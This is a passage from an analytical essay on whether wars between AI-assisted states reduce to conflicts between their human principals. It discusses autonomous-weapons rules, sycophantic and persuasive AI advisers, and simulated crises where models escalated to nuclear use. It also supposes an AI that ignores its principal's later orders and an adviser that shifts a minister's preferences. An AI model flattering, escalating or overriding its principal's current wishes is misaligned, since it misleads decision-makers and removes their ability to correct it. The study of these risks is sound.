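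But nobody has the authority over A and B that an exchange has over everyone who trades on it. Nobody can undo a missile strike either, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades of that afternoon.

Each side could still slow down its own AI, but competition may discourage this. Suppose that pausing for approval when its rival doesn't lowers a side's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.4. War is then worth 20 to that side and 40 to its rival. If they settle halfway along the bargaining range, the side that pauses gets 40 and its rival gets 60. Suppose also that a flash war breaks out with probability *q* if neither side pauses, and that a pause by either side prevents it. Each side gets 50 if both pause, and expects 50 − 20*q* if neither does. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.5. At any lower risk, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, and neither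 pauses.

The model assumes that speed wins wars, but how much speed matters depends on the weapon. A few minutes can decide whether a missile defence works, and seconds may matter in a cyberattack. But a government deciding whether to start a war over territory usually loses little by waiting a day, and states hide nuclear weapons in submarines partly so that their leaders don't have to rush. The speed argument is therefore strong for defence against attacks already under way, but weak for decisions to start a war unless each side fears that the other's AI will strike first.

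This seems to be the usual commitment problem between principals, as a defender of the reduction claim can say. But, as with preventive war, it would help if each side could prove to the other how its AI will behave, and that takes technical work.

### What governments have committed to

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping that phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

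The 2023 text requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different three to approve them again before the military fields them. It exempts some weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that target only equipment and defend a base, or a ship with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. So the directive waives this review in one of the situations where the speed argument is strongest.

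The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so it wouldn't cover an AI that negotiated for the United States or advised the president that war was inevitable. It also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as an official quoted by Breaking Defense noted when the new version came out. A commander can exercise judgement by sending out a weapon that then picks its own targets, so the directive permits mandates as well as approval. But it also says that military AI must follow principles under which people can switch off a system that misbehaves, which seems to rule out weapons that can't be recalled.

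In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and that people can monitor and correct. It also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it doesn't specify how much human judgement the new directive should require. In a letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left time to analyse the risks to American troops. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, a route to flash war that isn't in the fault tree.

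American targeting doctrine had already begun to change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, describes a revision approved in April 2026 but not released to the public. The revision envisages a shift from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor, so people would roughly go from approving actions to vetoing them. It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which is the competitive pressure described in the model above. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing only current practice.

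The power to veto an AI system's actions does little good if nobody monitors the system. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, which aren't binding. The office that helps teach staff about those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the department is in a hurry. A memo reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm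 up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a new command for drones and other unmanned weapons to begin operating in October 2027.

Congress may write some of these rules into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that leave people with ultimate responsibility for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to rewrite than a directive, but this one would keep the vague word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of countries and campaign groups want lethal autonomous weapons regulated or banned.

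The clearest commitment between rivals concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty, doesn't define human control or provide for inspections, and doesn't cover conventional or cyber war. A president with six minutes to approve a launch on an AI's advice would arguably still be in control. The two governments could also let AIs run a conventional war until someone had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

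### Subordinates who refuse

These rules mostly concern leaders, or whoever operates the weapon. But leaders have always needed subordinates, who can delay, ask for the order in writing, or refuse.

The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. His computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warnings. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

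Petrov's case is weaker evidence for human refusal than it seems. The Soviet leaders presumably didn't want to start a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight, so Petrov did what they wanted. An intent-aligned AI with his good judgment would have done the same. The danger is that an AI might lack that judgment, which would be a failure of capability.

A better example of refusal comes from August 1991, when hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed. The plotters knew what they wanted and may well have stood by it on reflection, so consulting them would not have helped. Intent-aligned AIs working for them would have attacked if able.

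Replacing soldiers with AIs also replaces many separate judgements with copies of one. If an order passes through 20 officers and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. If 20 copies of an AI with the same 10% chance of refusing take their places, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal is closer to 10%. If the AI is perfectly obedient, the chance is zero. Real officers are less independent than this, and a leader can replace one who refuses. Still, a leader who needs thousands of people to cooperate has less freedom to act than one who needs only a data centre.

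If a war goes ahead because obedient AIs have replaced soldiers who could have refused to fight, the motive for it is entirely human, but the replacement still made the war more likely.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues propose a different design called law-following AI. These AI agents would refuse to break the law even when their principals told them to, especially when the agents exercise government power. Soldiers in many countries already have a similar duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders.

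A natural objection is that an AI which refuses its principal's order is not trying to do what its principal wants, so it isn't fully intent-aligned. One could reply that the principal is the state, not whoever runs it, and that the state expresses its wishes through its laws. The AI would then be obeying the state when it refused a minister's illegal order. This reply works well in the case of a coup, but less well when the government, the legislature and the voters all want an illegal war.

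Another problem is who decides what the law allows. The White House memorandum requires military AI to comply with the law, but it also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI that American forces depend on. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. NDTV reports that Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon by insisting that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A company set the limits in that dispute, whereas law-following AI would have them built into the system. If the government can remove these limits at will, they offer little protection against a bad government, but if it can't, an AI that misreads the law might refuse to defend the country.

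Understanding the law perfectly would settle only some disputes. The law may forbid A from attacking B to get the resource, but two law-following AIs could still disagree over whether A should get 40 or 60.

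## How can AI advice change whether people fight?

Suppose A's minister and B's minister make every decision themselves and use their AIs only as advisers. Defenders of the reduction claim accept that engineers can make AIs better advisers, so they can welcome technical work on this. But that concession is small only if bad advice rarely causes a war between sides that would otherwise have settled.

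An AI advising a minister could change whether people fight by misjudging a rival's strength or resolve, overlooking a settlement that both sides would have accepted, flattering the minister about her position, or gradually changing what she wants.

### Misjudging the rival

Let *V* be the value of the disputed resource, and let *c*A and *c*B be what each side would lose by fighting. Each minister has her own estimate of her side's chance of winning, *p*A for A and *p*B for B. A will refuse any share below *p*A × *V* − *c*A, and B will refuse any share below *p*B × *V* − *c*B. Since the shares have to add up to *V*, a settlement that satisfies both exists only if

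(*p*A + *p*B − 1) × *V* ≤ *c*A + *c*B.

The left side measures how much the two estimates disagree, in units of the resource. The right side is what the two parties would save by not fighting.

In the running example, *V* is 100, war would cost each side 20, and each side's true chance of winning is 0.5. If both advisers report 0.5, the left side is zero and there is plenty of room for a deal. If each adviser instead puts its own side's chance at 0.75, the left side is 50, which is more than the 40 on the right. Each minister now thinks war is worth 55, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. They fight, although war is actually worth only 30 to each.

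Whether a deal is possible depends only on the sum of the two estimates, so one very overconfident adviser can do as much harm as two mildly overconfident ones. If B's adviser correctly gives 0.5, no deal is possible once A's adviser goes above 0.9. A pessimistic adviser can also offset an optimistic one. If A's minister believes 0.75 and B's believes 0.25, they can agree on anything that gives A between 55 and 95. B's minister avoids a war but gives up territory she could have kept.

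So a government may have a reason to want a slightly optimistic adviser. Suppose A's adviser gives 0.65, B's gives 0.5, and the ministers settle halfway between their limits. A gets 57.5 instead of 50. If B then finds an equally optimistic adviser, each side gets 50 again, but with much less room for further error. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of which AI to deploy as a game, and give examples where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Their examples involve AIs that act for their owners, but choosing an adviser can have the same structure.

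The kind of error an AI makes matters as well as its size. When both sides consult the same AI, its mistakes about the evidence tend to cancel out, but flattery makes both sides overestimate their chances. For example, if both governments use a model that overrates tanks, it might give A, which has more tanks, a 0.75 chance of winning and B a 0.25 chance. Both numbers are wrong, but they sum to 1, so the ministers can still settle. A model that flatters whoever is asking might give each side a 0.75 chance, which makes it harder to settle.

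Even flawless advisers would not prevent every war of this kind. Suppose each side has secretly built a weapon that has an even chance of working. If only one weapon works, the side that has it is certain to win, and if both work, each side has an even chance. A minister who knows only that her own weapon works should put her chance of winning at 0.75. When both weapons work, both advisers will correctly say 0.75, and no settlement will satisfy both ministers unless they can show each other that their weapons work.

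An adviser can also misjudge how much the rival would lose in a war. B would actually lose 20, so it will refuse any share below 30. If A's adviser estimates B's loss at 35, A's minister will expect B to accept as little as 15, and she may threaten war unless A gets 80. The bargaining range is as wide as before, but her demand is outside it. Whether they fight then depends on whether she backs down when B refuses.

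### Missing a settlement

The formula assumes that A and B are dividing a fixed total, but real disputes often involve several things that the parties value differently. Suppose the resource is a port and a mine. A values the port at 70 and the mine at 30, and B values them the other way round. Splitting each one equally gives both sides 50, while giving A the port and B the mine gives both 70. If bad estimates have convinced both ministers that war is worth 55, they will reject the equal split but still accept the trade. An adviser that finds such trades can therefore make up for one that gives badly calibrated estimates.

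But A's adviser has to guess what B wants, and B may hide how much it wants the mine to get something extra for accepting it. A mediator that talks to both sides might find the swap more easily.

Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK. In small groups, participants wrote their opinions on a social or political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how strongly the members would endorse each. The group then criticised a statement and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards, but people who only exchanged opinions did not move closer together.

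*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a modest margin. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the original researchers thought the main benefit was that an AI can mediate quickly, fairly and for many people at once. The same review notes that the system gave minority opinions extra weight after taking in the group's criticisms.

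Later work has raised doubts about whether people would use such a mediator and what it should aim for. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), another review, describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation run by an AI. The study did not test what the mediator would have written. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the philosophical objection that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine the free exchange of reasons that deliberation is for. A minister might similarly worry about a mediator that is rewarded for every signature, whatever the terms of the treaty.

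The bigger difference from a dispute between states is that Tessler's participants had nothing to gain by lying to the mediator. B's minister could gain by claiming that she would rather fight than accept less than 60, so the mediator has to work out whether she is bluffing, which was the original problem.

### Taking the minister's side

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users or praises them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided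 with the poster in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had blamed them, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

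People who got the flattering advice were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. Because these figures compare one kind of AI reply with another, it's unclear whether flattery made people less willing to make peace or candour made them more willing, but the AI adviser's design did affect their willingness.

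In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, and offered this as a possible explanation. An adviser with this habit would be poor at guessing what B will accept and unlikely to suggest the swap between the port and the mine.

These were personal quarrels, and the participants reported only what they were willing to do. The effect was also weakest in real conflicts, perhaps because people already knew a lot about them, and a minister should know much more about the conflicts she deals with. But 10% is still a lot for one conversation, and a minister might consult her AI every day.

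Feeling in the right can also rule out a deal, even when neither side overestimates its chances of winning. Suppose both ministers know that the odds are even. If each has become so sure of her cause that she would rather fight than accept less than 60, no settlement is possible.

### Changing what the minister wants

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) list the unintended corruption of human preferences as one way an intent-aligned AI could contribute to conflict. In their toy case, an AI adviser overestimates how hawkish its principals are, and its advice makes them more hawkish.

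For example, suppose A's minister counts a war as a loss of 20, largely because she cares about civilians, but her AI estimates that she counts it as a loss of 10. To make its briefings useful to her, the AI leaves out most of its information on civilian deaths and explains at length how a weak response would look. If her own figure moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's estimate each month, it will be about 11 after a year. If the AI then asks how bad she thinks a war would be, she will sincerely say 11, and the AI will conclude that its estimate was nearly right all along.

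If the AI also adjusts its estimate towards her answers at the same rate, they meet at 15. That is better, but she has still become more willing to fight without either of them intending it.

If both ministers end up at 11, they can still agree on any split between 39/61 and 61/39, so this change doesn't cause a war by itself. But, as with cheaper wars, it leaves less room for other mistakes. Before the change, the ministers could still settle if both put their own chance of winning as high as 0.7. Now that limit is 0.61.

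This failure is hard to classify. It doesn't look like misalignment by Christiano's definition, because the AI was always trying to give the minister what it thought she wanted. It looks more like incompetence, since the AI misread her at the start and then failed to notice its own influence on her. But that assumes she had a definite view to misread. If she had never seriously thought about how to weigh civilian deaths against territory, her opinion might have depended on whatever she read first, and even an excellent adviser has to put something first. In that case neither label fits well, and "what the principal wants" no longer refers to one thing.

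Flattery is easier to call misalignment, at least when an AI tells the minister whatever will win her approval. Defenders of the reduction claim can therefore fairly set aside a war caused by such an AI, but they can't set aside the toy case on those grounds. They could call the toy case human error, but a differently designed adviser would have left the minister as she was.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the policies and done about eight hours of paid research, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI moved them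 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, each person could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

The researchers had told these AIs to persuade, which an honest adviser would not be trying to do. But the AIs' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. Without limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An adviser that is only being thorough will also make many claims, so it might persuade its principal without trying to.

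After five to ten months, the AI's effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single briefing will therefore probably not change a minister permanently, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the effect of hundreds of briefings. They also measured opinions about policy, which can change without a change in underlying values.

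### When the AI decides alone

Most AI experiments that resemble war have no human participants. They show what models do when they are in charge, so they are evidence about AI advice only if a model recommends roughly what it would do itself.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war, which was 1,000 on the paper's scale. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons was 450.

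At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because random accidents that Payne built into the game raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever picked one. If models also leave concessions out of their advice, a minister could get a long list of options that omits the one that would end the crisis.

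The forecasts bear directly on estimates of a rival's resolve. Claude's forecasts were almost unbiased on average, but when it underestimated a rival, it did so by an average of 172 points, more than a third of the way from nothing to a nuclear strike. A minister who checked only the average bias would have missed these large errors and thought the adviser very reliable.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won, while in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75%. An AI adviser that advises patience for months might therefore recommend an attack as an ultimatum runs out, and tests that used only calm, open-ended scenarios would not reveal this.

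Several features of the study make these figures unreliable as a forecast. In the simulation, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further that turn, so a player who wanted to win had little reason to make concessions. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them cunning and dramatic, and in some scenarios told a model that its opportunity might not come again. He ran only 21 games, which he acknowledges is a small number, and had no human players for comparison.

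As Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues had already found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to respond sensibly to differences between opponents. Those models are now several generations old, but the much newer models Payne tested still escalated.

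A human reader could catch some of these errors. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of empty threats might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike. It then forecast only another threat, and the game ended that turn in full nuclear war, partly through an accident. A minister reading that analysis might have taken the warning more seriously than Gemini did, or she might have skipped to the forecast. None of these experiments gave a person an AI adviser during a crisis, so they don't show which is more likely.

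### Can ministers protect themselves?

Rulers have always had flatterers and warmongers around them. Sensible rulers consult several advisers and discount what each one says, and a defender of the reduction claim may expect them to treat AIs the same way.

Even crude discounting of AI advice helps. Suppose A's minister knows that when her AI's estimate is 0.75, the true figure is 0.75 half the time and 0.5 the other half. She should treat the estimate as 0.625. If B's minister does the same, each values war at 42.5, and they can reach a deal that would have been impossible if both had taken the advice literally.

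But people may not discount flattering advice unless someone tells them to. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. This made no significant difference to the effect of flattery. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more. However, people can know that an adviser is an AI without knowing that it flatters, and a minister with proper training might do better.

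Comparing advisers works best when they make different mistakes, so it will do little about flattery if most of the available models flatter, as those 11 did. It could make things worse, because participants rated the sycophantic replies more highly and placed more trust in the AI that gave them. A minister who tries five models and keeps the one she likes best may well be choosing the one that flatters her most. She also can't rely on spotting errors as she reads, because Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much of what a persuader said was false and how far people felt that it had lied or made things up.

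Comparing advisers' track records works better. An adviser is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Wars are too rare to provide much of a record, but an AI can make hundreds of smaller forecasts, such as whether B will move its ships by Friday. Calibration research could produce advisers that are well calibrated on these forecasts, and could test whether they remain so in a crisis with a deadline.

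The over-optimism formula also suggests a simple test for flattery. The minister could give her AI the same evidence twice, once as A's minister and once as B's, and each time ask for her own side's chance of winning. If a draw is impossible, the two answers should add up to 1. If they add up to 1.5, the AI is skewing its estimates to please whichever side is asking. The AI might recognise the test, so developers would have to disguise it in many different ways.

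Making models less prone to flatter users probably means changing how developers train them. If developers reward the answers that users like, and people in a quarrel like being told they are right, training will favour models that take the user's side. Clifton and colleagues recommend studying what feedback people give AIs in conflict situations and how to improve it. Developers could ask users to rate the advice months later, when they know how the quarrel turned out.

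Accurate advice can sometimes lead to war. In the earlier example of a shift in power, B expected 30 from fighting at once and at most 25 from waiting for A to grow stronger. If B's minister hadn't noticed that A was growing stronger, she would have settled. A well-calibrated adviser would tell her, and she might then choose to fight.

Research on mediation could help in a case like this, because B needs a deal that still protects it after A has grown stronger. But both ministers would have to trust the mediator. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when rival parties use the same persuasive AI, whoever builds it can favour one side, for instance by deciding which positions it will argue for. If a company in A's country built the mediator, B's minister would need more than the company's word that it wasn't steering her towards A's preferred deal.

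## How does delegated bargaining differ from bargaining between people?

In delegated bargaining, the AIs make and accept offers for their principals without asking about each one. A principal may hear nothing until her AI has signed a deal or the talks have failed, whereas a minister who takes bad advice still decides for herself whether to fight. Those who claim that AI conflict reduces to conflict between principals expect this to make little difference, since each AI has the same goals as its principal. Testing that requires a model that represents the AIs' choices separately from the principals' interests.

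### Two games at once

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models delegation as a game with two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for their principals. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront road, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. The table lists car 1's payoff first.

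| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

In the original example, the passengers may have different goals from their cars, such as a scenic drive. Suppose instead that they have the same payoffs as the cars, so alignment is perfect. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they tossed a coin for sole use of the motorway, each would get 4 on average. But the loser could get 3 instead of 2 by joining the winner, so the toss helps only if the result is binding.

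Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best reply to what the others are doing. If the other car is on the motorway, a car can get 3 or 2. A car that picks a road at random expects 2.5, which is halfway, so it scores 0.5.
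- Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the average payoff. It is 1 only if all the agents want the same thing. On the version that the researchers use in their experiments, the two cars score about 0.35.
- Collective capability is how much the agents gain by working together, as a share of what they could gain. The starting point is their worst Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

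Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible. If individual alignment and individual capability are both perfect, the limit is

loss ≤ r* × (1 − CC) × (w* − w0) + R.

CC is collective capability, w* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach (4 for the cars), and w0 is their average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium (3). Without a binding toss, the cars do no better than that equilibrium, so CC is 0. The term r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' and is 1 here because the payoffs are identical. R corrects for differences in conversion rates between principals, so it is 0 here. The loss is therefore at most 1 × (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) + 0 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose by getting 3 instead of 4.

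R matters when one principal has more at stake than another. Suppose the second passenger is rushing to hospital and every outcome matters ten times as much to her, but her car uses the same numbers as before. It still ranks the outcomes exactly as she does, so it is still perfectly aligned. A binding coin toss now gives the passengers 4 and 40 on average, a mean of 22. Always giving her the motorway would give them 2 and 60, a mean of 31. R is 9, even though both cars are aligned and cooperate perfectly. In the same way, two aligned AIs might reach a deal that nobody could improve for both sides, but give too little to the side that needs more. (Measuring this loss means comparing one principal's gains with another's, and hostile states are unlikely to agree on how to do that.)

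The loss can be much worse than in a traffic jam. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can lose almost the whole range of possible payoffs. Suppose two agents get 100 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while an agent that defects alone gets 101 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 100.

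In simulations of randomly generated games, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment also proved much easier to estimate from limited data than capability, because estimating capability requires seeing the agents act both alone and together. Two rival states may have no record of their AIs bargaining with each other before a crisis starts.

### Would human drivers do any better?

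Two human drivers with these payoffs would also both take the motorway. The theorem shows that alignment isn't enough for good outcomes, but not that AI adds a cause of conflict. It compares what the principals get with the best they could have got, whereas the reduction claim compares it with what they would have got without AI.

If the drivers would get 3 with or without self-driving cars, the jam comes from their preferences and the roads. If they would have taken turns and got 4, but their cars can't, each driver gets 1 less because of how the cars are designed. If the drivers would have got stuck, but the cars can hold a binding coin toss, each driver gets 1 more by delegating. Delegation counts against the claim that AI conflict reduces to conflict between human principals only if it changes the game.

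Sourbut and colleagues take the agents as given and say they do not focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agent. Economists have studied that choice for decades.

### Hiring someone tougher than you

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that extortionists employ thugs partly because a thug will carry out a threat that his employer might not carry out once the threat had failed. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1989) quotes this observation and draws the general lesson that a person may get better results by handing decisions to an agent whose preferences differ from their own.

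In his example, a monopoly firm faces a newcomer that will enter the market only if it expects no fight. To add some numbers, say the firm earns 10 alone, 4 if it shares the market and 1 if it fights. A manager who cares only about profit will share, so the newcomer enters and the firm earns 4. A manager who would rather fight than share keeps the newcomer out, and the firm earns 10 without fighting.

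The same trick works in the dispute between states A and B over 100 units, where war is worth 30 to each. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B's minister would accept 31, so A keeps 69. But if B has first handed the decision to an AI that would rather fight than take less than 65, A's best offer is 65, because keeping 35 is still better than war. B gains 34 by appointing an AI more warlike than its minister. This works only if A knows about the AI and B's minister can't overrule it. It can also fail if A has done the same, since the two AIs may have made incompatible commitments.

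Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both sides can choose such a delegate. Two owners each hire a manager and decide how much to reward him for profit and how much for sales. The managers learn each other's incentives and then choose how much to produce. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and the price is 40 minus the total number of units produced. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100.

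One owner might instead base her manager's incentives 40% on profit and 60% on sales revenue. Her manager now acts as if a unit cost only 4, so he makes 14 units, and the other manager cuts back to 8. The first firm earns 112 and its rival earns 64. If both owners do this, each firm makes 12 units and earns 72, and an owner who alone goes back to rewarding only profit earns 64. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their managers' incentives, though their customers pay lower prices.

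In this model the owners want only profit, but each ends up worse off than if both firms had maximised it. Fershtman and Judd conclude that such owners will almost never tell their managers to maximise profit, as long as the managers know each other's incentives.

But delegation can also make rivals gentler. When firms with differentiated products compete by setting prices, Fershtman and Judd find that each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the other firm will then raise its prices too. Sklivas (1987) likewise finds that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they choose quantities and more like a cartel when they choose prices. A rival responds to an aggressive manager by producing less in the quantity game, but by cutting its own prices in the price game. So whether governments would want warlike AIs depends partly on whether they expect their rivals to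 back down or to respond in kind.

Some evidence suggests that real firms do this. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Bloomfield found signs that firms adjust production when a rival discloses that it pays its chief executive partly for revenue, but found no similar evidence when rivals keep such contracts secret. The evidence is only descriptive, but it fits the theory, because a tough delegate can deter only those who know about him.

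Delegation may help ordinary people bargain too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they programmed an agent to play for them. Its explanation is that programming an agent commits people to a course of action, so they can't change it in response to the other player's moves, and their emotions have less effect.

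Principals were choosing delegates long before AI, as a defender of the reduction claim can point out. But a human delegate has his own reasons to back down, such as not wanting to die, and it is hard to know how stubborn he is. A government might be able to build an AI that is exactly as stubborn as the government wants and demonstrate this to its rivals, which would make the old strategy of choosing a stubborn delegate much more effective.

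### Is an AI that ignores orders still aligned?

Suppose B's minister tells her AI to reject any offer below 65, and to ignore her if she later changes her mind. A offers 40. The minister now wants to accept, because war would be worth only 30, but the AI follows her original instruction and goes to war. It is unclear whether the AI was trying to do what she wanted, because her instruction conflicts with her current preference.

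Christiano's definition doesn't specify whether an aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants now or what she wanted when she deployed it. If her current wants count, the AI stopped being aligned when it ignored her. But an AI aligned in this sense can't make a threat credible if its principal would regret carrying it out, and a rival who knows this can safely offer 31. If her wants at deployment count, including her wish to be bound, the AI was aligned throughout. This second reading fits better with the definition of unendorsed conflict, which also refers to the time of deployment.

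On the second reading, it matters whether she judged the gamble well. Suppose she could have got an even split by negotiating in person. If she thinks the AI has a 90% chance of getting her 65 and a 10% chance of starting a war that leaves her with 30, she expects 61.5, so she may well stand by her decision even if war breaks out. If the chance of war is really 50%, she should expect only 47.5. She wouldn't have deployed the AI had she known this, so a war in this case is arguably unendorsed.

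An AI that actually likes war isn't intent-aligned by Christiano's definition, even if its principal gave it that taste on purpose. Vickers, and Fershtman and Judd, therefore describe a reason for principals not to want intent-aligned AIs. A defender of the reduction claim can exclude AIs that like war, because premise 1 of the argument for the claim says that each AI pursues its principal's aims. But the claim then wouldn't cover some of the AIs that rival states have most reason to build.

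People routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, and this makes sense when the agent's competence makes up for the difference. But *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that delegating everything to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, even if the AI is transparent and rational, and predicts that opaque systems will make this harder. A minister who can't recall her AI comes close to delegating everything, since she can't take back control of decisions it turns out to handle badly.

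### Programs that read each other

Strategic delegation works only if the rival can see what kind of agent it faces. Computer programs can go further, because one program can read another's code and choose its actions accordingly.

Take the surprise-attack game from earlier. Peace is worth 50 to each side, attacking alone is worth 90, being the only one attacked is worth 0, and war is worth 30 to each. Two ministers who have to choose at the same moment will both attack. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having each player submit a program that makes the choice. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. So each minister can submit this one:

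*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack.*

If both sides submit this program, the two texts match and each side gets 50. If B's minister submits anything else, the texts don't match, so A's program attacks and B gets at most 30. She therefore has no reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, and it needs neither a court to enforce it nor future rounds in which to punish cheating.

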